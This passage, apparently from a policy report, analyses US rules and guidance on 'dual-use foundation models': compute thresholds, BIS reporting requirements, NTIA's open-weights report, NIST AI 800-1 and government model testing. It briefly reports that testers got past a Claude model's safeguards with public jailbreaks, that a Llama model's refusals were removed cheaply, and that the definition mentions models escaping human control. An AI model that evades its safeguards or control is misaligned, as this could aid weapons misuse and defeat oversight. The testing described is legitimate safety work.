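The Treasury Department also used computing thresholds in a rule on American investment in Chinese companies that work on sensitive technologies, including AI. It issued the rule on 28 October 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bans certain investments in companies developing an AI system trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>24</sup> if trained primarily on biological sequence data. Above 10<sup>23</sup>, investors must notify the Treasury. The rule also covers some systems regardless of computing power because of their intended use, such as military use.

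The Treasury's ban has a general threshold ten times lower than the 2023 order's and a biological threshold ten times higher. These thresholds would have applied to four of the models discussed above as follows.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above the order's interim threshold? | Treasury rule, if a Chinese company were developing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No | Investment banned |
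| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | Investor must notify |
| Evo 2 (40 billion) | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes, the biological one | Investment banned |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Yes, the biological one | Investor must notify |

Heim and Koessler had advised that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. The Treasury's rule followed that pattern, requiring notification at the lowest threshold and banning investment at the higher ones. But it banned investment at a level where Executive Order 14110 had not even required a report. The difference makes some sense, because a low threshold for investments in China imposes no paperwork on American developers. The rule is based on a separate executive order from August 2023, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not remove the rule's legal basis.

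In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule for advanced chips and model weights. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries, and it set the threshold for these "controlled models" at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Published open-weight models were exempt. Biden's order had used the same number as a temporary substitute for a capability test, but the BIS rule used it to determine whether a company needed a licence, with no separate test of whether a model could help anyone make a weapon.

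The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The computing threshold remained in use elsewhere, including in state laws on frontier models.

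## The duty to report to the Commerce Department

Section 4.2(a) of the 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies planning a model above the computing threshold. It also specified what the reports had to include.

### What companies had to report

The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so it began before there was a finished model to test. Biden did not explain how a company demonstrates an intent. Companies had to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about three subjects:

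- Training. They had to describe their current and planned work on such models, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process.
- Weights. They had to say who owned the model weights, who held them, and how they protected them.
- Red-team results. They had to report how a finished model performed in tests based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done to improve the results. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests on the interim list of subjects, which began with biological weapons.

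A company could report its training activities and who owned and possessed its model weights without knowing whether the model was dangerous. Ownership and possession can differ because a developer may store its weights on another company's servers, or a thief may take them. Only the red-team results concerned what a model could do, and a company that had run no weapons-related tests had no results on weapons to report.

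Section 4.2(a)(ii) created a separate duty for anyone, including an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, whether or not it was being used to train a model.

### An industrial survey that asks about safety

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information needed to administer the act, including for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. BIS had long used this power to survey industries, usually about topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. Asking whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen is very different, and BIS had to explain the connection, which it did in the preamble to a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024.

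Manufacturers already use AI in military products, including aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve all of these. It argued that the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models and whether to encourage more to do so. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable, since an unpredictable one could cause a fatal accident, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, noted that officials might use the companies' answers to identify models secure enough for defence work.

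BIS also wrote that the government had to prepare the defence industry in case foreign adversaries or non-state actors used these models to develop weapons. It said red-team results would help officials decide whether to invest in countermeasures or in better protection against theft.

That last step is the least convincing. Any buyer might ask a supplier the other questions about its product, but results on dangerous capabilities mainly concern harm to the public. Officials sometimes described the purpose as protecting the public. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview reported by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". However, the act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security, so BIS could probably have justified questions about terrorism without citing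 the needs of arms manufacturers.

The power was also limited. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the information-gathering power in the act's Title VII, which Biden used, from Title I, which lets the government make a company accept contracts or put government orders first. Section 4.2(a) did not require a developer to change a model, sell it or keep it off the market.

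### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report, but did not mention a survey. A law firm's briefing, Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), linked the survey to the White House's statement only in September, after BIS had described the survey in its proposal.

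Little is public about what companies reported. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The department did not name the companies, say how many there were or describe any result. Section 705 forbids the government to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company reported a model that came close to meeting the weapons clause.

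The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a "pilot". It was a single request, although Biden had asked for continuing reports, and it went only to companies that BIS already knew about.

### The rule that BIS proposed in September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule for a permanent system in which companies would have to report without being asked. BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order, so the details below describe what it would have required.

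On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, acquiring or building a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to clarify one, unless BIS granted more time. After its last notice, the company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had no such activities to report.

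BIS defined "company" to include universities, research centres and non-profits, but estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, and possibly none. It expected respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. BIS also made the cluster test harder to meet by raising the minimum network speed from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300.

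According to Mayer Brown, failure to report could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Prison would be the stronger deterrent, since a company that can afford such a training run could easily pay the fine.

The proposed rule would have let BIS ask about more than the order listed. Its preamble attributes four subjects to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, which contains only three. The fourth is other information about safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The proposed rule adds that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed subjects. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that this would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities".

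The proposal set no lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences, so it would have covered them only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS said it would cover biological models above the order's lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> in a separate survey, but gave no date or draft questions.

### Compute alone triggered the notice

Proposed section 702.7(a) applies to "any AI model training run" above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and does not mention broad data, parameters or danger. Paragraph (c) defines a dual-use foundation model, but the definition matters only because paragraph (b) uses the term when listing the subjects of BIS's questions. BIS nevertheless described the proposal in the preamble as being about dual-use foundation models, and a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss labels the first trigger "Dual-use Foundational Model Training".

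A company that used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather would have had to notify BIS, even though the model is too narrow to meet the definition. It could then have answered most of BIS's questions by saying that it had no dual-use foundation model. A dangerous general model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have triggered a notice, as was also the case under the order's interim threshold.

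The definition could have mattered more for a company that had already notified BIS for another reason. Paragraph (b) refers to the weights of "any dual-use foundation models", and paragraph (c) contains no computing threshold. BIS could therefore have asked a company with one very large training run, or only a large cluster, about its smaller models too. The company would then have had to decide whether those models met the definition, including its weapons clause. However, BIS wrote in the preamble that it intended the requirements to apply to models that met its technical conditions.

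In the preamble, BIS quoted the definition only as far as "any combination of those matters" and left out the three examples without marking the omission, so a reader of the preamble alone would not learn that the definition mentions weapons. Paul, Weiss repeated the shortened version in a footnote, though its annex has the full text. Paragraph (c) of the rule includes all three examples and the sentence on safeguards.

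The preamble mentions weapons elsewhere, in a passage that repeats the order's interim wording on biological weapons and "non-state actors". The rule omits that wording and requires the results of "relevant AI red-team testing", so the binding text mentions weapons only in the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described tests of whether a model can "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop CBRN weapons. Like NTIA's paraphrase, it omitted "substantially".

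### One developer's reporting cycle

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and an invented company, Larkfield, decided that March to train a general language model on rented chips. The model will have 500 billion parameters and learn from 40 trillion tokens, which will take about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training will run from September to December. The dates when BIS writes to the company are also invented, but the intervals come from the proposal.

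| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 15 April 2025 | Larkfield notifies BIS, because the run will start within six months |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | Answers are due. Larkfield can describe its plans and security but has no weights or test results yet |
| 10 June | BIS tells Larkfield that its answer on security is incomplete |
| 24 June | The revised answer is due |
| 15 July and 15 October | Larkfield notifies BIS again and answers any new questions |
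| 15 January 2026 | Larkfield reports that the run continued through the last quarter and has ended |
| 1 February | BIS asks for red-team results |
| 3 March | The results are due |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Larkfield confirms seven times that it has no new activities to report |

Neither the order nor the proposal required a company to wait for BIS before releasing a model. If Larkfield's testers found in January 2026 that its model gave novices a lot of help with weapons, the company could still release it in February, before its answers were due.

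It is less clear whether Larkfield would have to report a later discovery. Suppose that in June 2026 the testers test the model again with better tools and find that it can give much more dangerous help than they first found. According to the preamble, Larkfield would have to report any "additions, updates, or changes" to its earlier information. But under the text of the rule, the quarterly message only had to confirm that there was no new training run or cluster, so Larkfield could send it in July without mentioning the discovery. BIS could have asked about it, but only if it had some reason to.

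The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offered a partial remedy in its comment on the proposal, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It recommended a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report to BIS.

### Authority, burden and secrecy

Critics objected that Biden was using a Korean War production law for an unrelated purpose. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that AI was not an emergency that justified such powers. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* said that "novel expansions" of the act should make Congress hesitate before renewing it.

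Bullock replied that section 705 is not confined to emergencies or to arms production. Presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000–2001. He accepted that the proposal was new in one respect, because BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry, including one of AI in 1994, and these reports would continue indefinitely. But nothing in the act forbids a continuing survey. James Baker, a former federal judge whom Bullock quotes, called section 705 "clearly written" and its authority "strong", though he too expected controversy if a president used it on AI companies.

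Bullock has the stronger legal argument, but using the power could be unwise even if it is lawful. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he complained that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

The companies best placed to sue didn't raise this objection. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of its information. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security, and to limit how it used the answers. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and Bullock thought a lawsuit unlikely.

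Republican politicians were among the sharpest critics of Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. But in February 2026, Trump's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and called using it this way far more coercive than the reporting requirement that Republicans had described as "overreach".

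SIIA (2024), a software industry association, supported the order's general aims but had concerns about quarterly reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted more clarity about how reporting would work. Bullock described the task as sending "an e-mail or two" every few months, but this understates the work, because answering open-ended questions takes much longer than sending a notice. BIS's figure of 5,000 hours is a better guide, and is still small compared with the cost of training. But more companies would have to report if the threshold stayed fixed. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the use of computing thresholds altogether.

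The worry about trade secrets is harder to dismiss. The Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to keep the reports confidential and secure, and to exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. BIS agreed that the information was "extremely sensitive" and pointed to the confidentiality rules in section 705. But a ban on publication does not prevent theft, and a foreign intelligence service would want to know how the leading American developers protect their weights and which dangerous tasks their models do well. BIS had not decided how to collect and store the answers, and asked commenters how it should do so.

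Reporting might also have discouraged testing. Mayer Brown expected BIS to use the reports when considering further controls, such as licensing. The rule required companies to report test results but not to run tests, so a company that feared such controls had a reason to test less.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

On 29 January 2024, BIS also published a proposal for cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to learn about foreign developers who rented American computers. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act. It combined sections 4.2(c) and (d) of Biden's order with an order on cyberattacks that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021.

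Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have to tell BIS within 15 days of learning of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would include the customer's name, address and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the training dates, and the measures protecting the weights.

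BIS copied all of section 3(k) into its definitions, including the weapons clause, but used very little of it. A model was reportable if it could help with malicious cyber activity and had either "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". In Biden's order, "technical conditions" are measures such as the amount of computing power. Helping novices with biological weapons would therefore not have made a foreign customer's model reportable.

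The cyber test was also much looser than the one in section 3(k), which refers to "powerful offensive cyber operations". BIS's list included social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) and disinformation, which almost any capable chatbot can help with. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* that the definition could cover any sufficiently large model. BIS planned to reduce the uncertainty by later publishing specific technical conditions, and a model that met them would automatically fall under the definition.

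One of BIS's examples shows how unclear the term was. An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the model's specifications do not meet the technical conditions. After training starts, "new insights about the model's capabilities" give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them, and the deal becomes reportable. But new insights about capabilities do not change how many operations the training uses. The example makes sense only if BIS thought technical conditions could include capabilities.

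Commenters questioned the proposal's purpose as well as its wording. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked BIS to explain which risks monitoring AI training was meant to address, and advised it to proceed only with the identity checks for now. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet businesses, feared that parts of the proposal would stifle AI innovation and burden cloud companies. SIIA argued that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers.

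Penalties were much heavier for cloud companies than for developers. A cloud company that failed to report a customer's training run could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a wilful violation, the maximum was a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year for a developer that failed to report its own model.

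## How agencies used the definition in guidance and studies

Federal agencies wrote about dual-use foundation models for more than a year, but none is known to have tested a model against every part of section 3(k). They mostly didn't need to, because they could write studies and voluntary guidelines about this kind of model without deciding which models qualified. Each agency kept the parts of the definition that suited its task.

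### Marginal risk in the open-weights report

In July 2024, NTIA published a report responding to section 4.6 of the 2023 order, which concerned the risks and benefits of developers publishing the weights of dual-use foundation models. NTIA copied the order's definition into the report's glossary but examined the narrower question of what difference publishing the weights makes.

NTIA's *Background* chapter defines the marginal risk of open weights as the risk they add compared with closed models or with other technologies. A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

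- It differs in size between models with public weights and models without them.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from weights that developers will publish in future, over and above those already public.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. Most public commenters supported this kind of comparison, among them Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla.

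The marginal-risk test can give a very different result from section 3(k). Suppose an open model and a closed one could both give novices the same help with a biological weapon. Both would meet the definition, which disregards refusals and filters. Under the marginal-risk test, their shared ability cancels out, and the remaining difference is mostly in their safeguards. Researchers removed the refusals from one open model, Llama 2-Chat 13B, for less than $200, whereas the developer of a closed model can filter questions, watch for misuse and cut off a user. NTIA therefore gave most weight to safeguards, which are irrelevant under the definition's last sentence. That was reasonable, since NTIA was studying the decision to publish.

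A drawback of the second and third conditions is that a large model's marginal risk can fall even as the total danger grows. This can happen when small models improve and narrow the gap with large ones. NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter points out that Llama 3 8B, which is too small for the definition, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Each dangerous release also raises the baseline for the next. NTIA saw the problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, but the three conditions do not count the danger of such a model.

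### What NTIA concluded about weapons

NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on CBRN tasks compared with information on the internet. This was too confident, because the RAND exercise, which NTIA cited repeatedly, and OpenAI's study had found no clear effect but had not ruled one out. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA described the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines as unclear, which fits the evidence better.

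If the confident version was right, no model available in July 2024 met the weapons clause, at least when compared with the internet. NTIA still used the term "dual-use foundation model" throughout for models that people were already downloading, whether or not they were dangerous.

NTIA expected that later models might pose such a risk, particularly if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) data, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning. It wanted researchers to study each of the four CBRN risks separately and to consider the whole process of making a weapon, because designing one may not be the hardest part. Under this demanding reading of the clause, help with a design matters only if the other steps are also achievable.

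For biology, NTIA went beyond the definition. It wrote that sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" belonged in the discussion, although tools above 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear. Its example was Evo (the predecessor of Evo 2), which it said "seems to fit most of the requirements" for a dual-use foundation model. Section 3(k) requires a model to meet all of them, and Evo, with 7 billion parameters, is below the minimum size. It is arguably too narrow as well.

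### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists three options and recommends that the government keep evaluating open models while building the capacity to respond. The other two options were to restrict the publication of weights or to accept and promote openness.

The NTIA report "Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights" found too little evidence in 2024 either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Banning the publication of weights would have made the missing evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers learn much from models they can download. A ban in one country also does little if developers elsewhere publish similar models. But nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, which was a reason to keep the option of restricting later models.

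Researchers mostly study models that are already available, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may emerge only after the developer has published them. NTIA proposed using the best closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway".

The time between the release of a closed model and that of an open model with similar abilities can be short. OpenAI released o3, a closed model, in April 2025, and published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August. After OpenAI retrained the open model to test the worst case, it scored about the same as o3 in SecureBio's biology tests. Here officials would have had less than four months to notice a dangerous ability and act, while NTIA took nine months to produce its own report.

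NTIA wanted the government to work in three steps:

1. Collect evidence, partly through audits of advanced closed models, which it thought the government should require where it had the authority. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and a set of possible responses.
2. Evaluate the evidence against those thresholds, and track the gap between closed and open models.
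3. Act when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible responses ranged from controls on physical materials or CBRN datasets to licensing, or a ban on publishing certain weights.

The agency acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It also advised officials to look beyond section 3(k) when choosing which models to watch. Its ten suggested factors include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, the number of people using a model, and the model's measured performance on particular tasks.

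Monitoring was a sensible choice given the evidence in 2024. But setting a threshold for weapons would have meant deciding how much help is too much, the same question raised by the word "substantially" in the definition. NTIA left such thresholds to others, apart from an illustration in an appendix.

### AI 800-1: seven objectives for developers

The order also told NIST to write guidelines for developers. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, published a first draft of these voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July 2024. It published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. People usually refer to both drafts by their series number, NIST AI 800-1.

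Both drafts reproduce the definition, but their scope differs from it in two ways. The institute covered only deliberate misuse by people, which leaves out the third example in section 3(k), a model that escapes human control. It also counted the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of real people without their consent among the harms to public safety. These harms are grave but differ in kind from the definition's own examples, so the institute was reading the definition's general language broadly.

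The definition's minimum size limited how many models the broad reading covered. NTIA observed that many models that generate images or video need no more than 10 billion parameters. The institute noted that people can misuse smaller, specialised models too, but excluded them from its guidelines.

The second draft sets out seven objectives:

| Objective | Main steps for the developer |
| --- | --- |
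| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, forecast the model's abilities from similar models, list who might misuse it and how, and estimate the likelihood and impact |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match each expected dangerous ability to safeguards, and set aside the time and resources to build them |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Assess the risk of theft by outsiders and staff, and secure the weights accordingly |
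| 4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Test the model's abilities, and have red teams attack its safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards, estimate the risk that remains, and change or delay the release if it is too high |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Look for misuse, plan responses, and protect outside researchers who report flaws |
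| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish regular reports on tests and safeguards, and share reports of misuse |

Most of the process depends on the *threat profile*, a short account of one way someone might misuse the model. It lists the person or group, the chain of tasks they would need to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that could follow. A developer might write one profile for an amateur seeking a known pathogen and another for a criminal gang attacking a hospital's computers, then design tests and safeguards for each.

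The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance is much more practical than section 3(k) and fills some of the gaps in the definition. The order did not say how much effort counts as an easy modification. The Institute advised testers to get the best performance they could from a model, including by fine-tuning it, and to allow for attackers with more resources than theirs. It also suggested a "margin of safety" for what attackers might discover after release, which should be larger for more severe or less certain risks.

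A model meets the definition whatever safeguards it has, but under AI 800-1 a developer may rely on safeguards when deciding whether to release the model, provided it has evidence that they work. If they do not work well enough, the guidelines recommend limiting or delaying the release, and in some cases delaying development. They also recommend halting further work on a model that is safe only while its weights stay secret if the developer cannot control the risk of theft.

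### Chemical and biological misuse

One example of misuse in the main text of the second draft is the risk that a model will "lower the barriers to the design, development, distribution, or use" of CBRN weapons. The institute left out "substantially" and "non-experts". The White House commitments of July 2023 had also left out both terms.

A long appendix covers chemical and biological misuse in more detail, but there is no equivalent for radiological and nuclear weapons. The appendix suggests three profiles for actors outside government: an organised violent group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Only the last profile clearly matches the weapons clause. The institute suggested paying particular attention to "less sophisticated actors" but did not restrict the assessment to them.

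Where the clause refers to a single "barrier", the appendix describes three kinds:

- Technical barriers are gaps in scientific knowledge and laboratory skill.
- Operational barriers include the need for money, facilities, equipment and materials.
- Motivational barriers include fear of being identified and the belief that the project is too difficult.

The institute recognised that removing technical barriers may do little harm while operational ones remain. It also included motivation, which is unusual. A model could encourage someone to attempt a weapons project by making it seem manageable, even if its advice did not improve their chances. The studies of novices discussed earlier focused on how well people performed, so they provide little evidence about that danger.

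Developers would decide which threats to study in detail by considering how severe the harm could be, how likely the model was to help someone overcome a barrier, and how much it would add to what that person could already do. For instance, a professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot's instructions.

The appendix then describes four kinds of test. Automated question sets are quick and can cover a field broadly. Assistant tasks require the model to give usable guidance on a specific job. In expert assessments, scientists probe the model and judge its answers. Uplift studies, like those described earlier, come closest to testing the condition in the weapons clause.

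The institute said an uplift study generally needs enough participants to "rule out concerning effect sizes". Active Site's laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 did not meet that standard, because its results were compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The institute also advised analysts to look closely at the best performers, who may pose a significant risk even when the average gain is small.

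One of the appendix's shortcuts is unsound as written. Because laboratory studies are expensive, the institute suggested that a developer could compare a new model with one that researchers had already studied. In its example, model A has provided "sufficient uplift" in the laboratory, and the developer of model B concludes that B's risk is manageable because B scores significantly lower on related questions. This doesn't follow, because B could be less capable than A and still be dangerous. The inference would work if the laboratory study had found model A to be safe.

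In *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its comments on the second draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected that the guidelines still centred on the biological risks of language models. The draft's appendix supports this criticism, since its advice on testing concentrates on models acting as laboratory assistants. The institute called specialised models such as protein designers an important potential source of risk, but said that evaluating them typically takes other methods.

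### What changed between the drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes that followed: an appendix on evaluation methods, separate appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, better guidance for open models, and advice for other companies in the supply chain.

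In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable, set a threshold for each threat profile, and document it. A developer following this advice would have had to decide how much help to novices was too much, in effect defining "substantially" in the weapons clause for its own model. The second draft instead recommends matching safeguards to expected abilities, a change missing from the agency's list. The new draft still refers to a company's "risk tolerances", but no longer recommends a threshold for each threat.

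Testers had few reliable ways to measure these risks, and a precise threshold can give a false impression of accuracy, so there were reasons to drop it. But without a threshold, a company can decide that its test results are acceptable after seeing them. Mowshowitz raised the same problem with Anthropic's 2026 system card, complaining that readers could not tell what result would have changed the company's decision.

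Because it emphasized marginal risk, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also told developers to compare a model with the tools already available to an attacker, including existing AI models. This baseline therefore rises with each generation of models. The first draft of the guidance had suggested a similar comparison, but the second made it part of the whole document's scope.

For open models, the institute changed an objective about "model theft" to one about unauthorised access and added "if necessary", because anyone can obtain public weights without stealing them. It also suggested that developers offer a model through an online service to learn about its effects before publishing the weights.

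The comment period for AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) named AI 800-2 on automated evaluations, AI 800-3 on statistical models for evaluations, and AI 800-4 on monitoring after release, but did not mention AI 800-1.

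NIST could have finished the drafts after the order was revoked, because it had also based them on the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force. But its priorities had changed. Its later documents deal with how to measure an AI system, and a developer can use them without knowing whether its model is a dual-use foundation model.

### Secure software development

NIST did finish its other main guidance on these models, Special Publication 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it published in July 2024. It adds AI-specific advice to NIST's existing framework for writing secure software, such as checking training data for tampering and protecting weights from theft or alteration.

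The title pairs "dual-use foundation models" with the much broader "generative AI", so developers did not have to work out whether their models were dangerous enough to qualify. The advice is useful even to a company that makes a harmless chatbot, because it also wants to keep intruders out. The advice is indirectly relevant to AI-assisted weapons, because someone who steals the weights of a capable closed model can remove its refusals.

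### Homeland Security and the Energy Department

Section 4.4 of the order required the Department of Homeland Security to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in general, so its report did not depend on the definition. According to the news site MeriTalk, the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office completed the 24-page report in late April 2024, but the department did not publish it until June.

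Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning that AI might give "malign actors" an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". "Malign actors" covers trained scientists as well as amateurs, and the warning sets no minimum for how much help AI must give them. The department was informing the president of a threat and did not need to separate regulated models from unregulated ones.

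According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, the report also found that AI developers had set up their own evaluations and red-team tests but conducted them differently. Three months later, NIST's first draft of AI 800-1 offered them a common procedure.

The Energy Department had to build tools and test environments to check whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among other hazards. NIST had to help make test environments available, in coordination with the department and the National Science Foundation. NTIA expected the department's planned programme, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, to use government supercomputers to study dual-use foundation models and their risks.

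The Department of Energy was the obvious choice for nuclear questions because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Outside testers may be unable to check a model's answers about these weapons because the information they would need is secret. That secrecy also makes it hard for the public to learn what the department's tests find.

### The October 2024 memorandum and the first published tests

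On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested. It gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two models before their release. The tests were to cover whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers. The Energy Department was to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and the National Security Agency for cyber threats.

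The memorandum told the U.S. AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on "dual-use foundation models", an instruction the institute cited in the second draft of AI 800-1. For testing, the memorandum used the term "frontier AI models", which it defined as general-purpose systems near the leading edge of performance. This avoided a circular problem, because officials can identify the leading models from published scores but would have to test a model for dangerous abilities before knowing whether it met section 3(k).

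The institute had already signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. It and its British counterpart published reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks and the ability to develop software and AI. The Claude report also covered the model's built-in safeguards, which the American testers got past in most cases with publicly known *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into answering questions it should refuse.

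In biology, the American testers mainly asked the models questions about research tasks and compared their scores with those of other models and human experts. In AI 800-1's terms, these tests were question sets, not uplift studies. They could show that a model knew a lot of biology, but not whether it lowered a barrier for novices, because no novices took part. The two institutes called their findings preliminary and did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

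This kind of testing continued after the order was revoked. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST reported that the institute, by then called CAISI, had agreements with three leading AI developers and was assessing models for "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains". CAISI also chaired a government task force on testing whose members included Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

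## Revocation, and the 2026 order on frontier models

Trump revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda in section 2 of Executive Order 14148, signed on 20 January 2025. The 2023 order on AI was item (ggg) on the list. He justified the whole list by accusing the previous administration of filling the government with unpopular and radical practices. He cited diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy as examples, and did not mention AI.

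Trump's objection to the AI order in particular is clearer from his campaign, which promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the promise in arguing that Trump later built something stricter.

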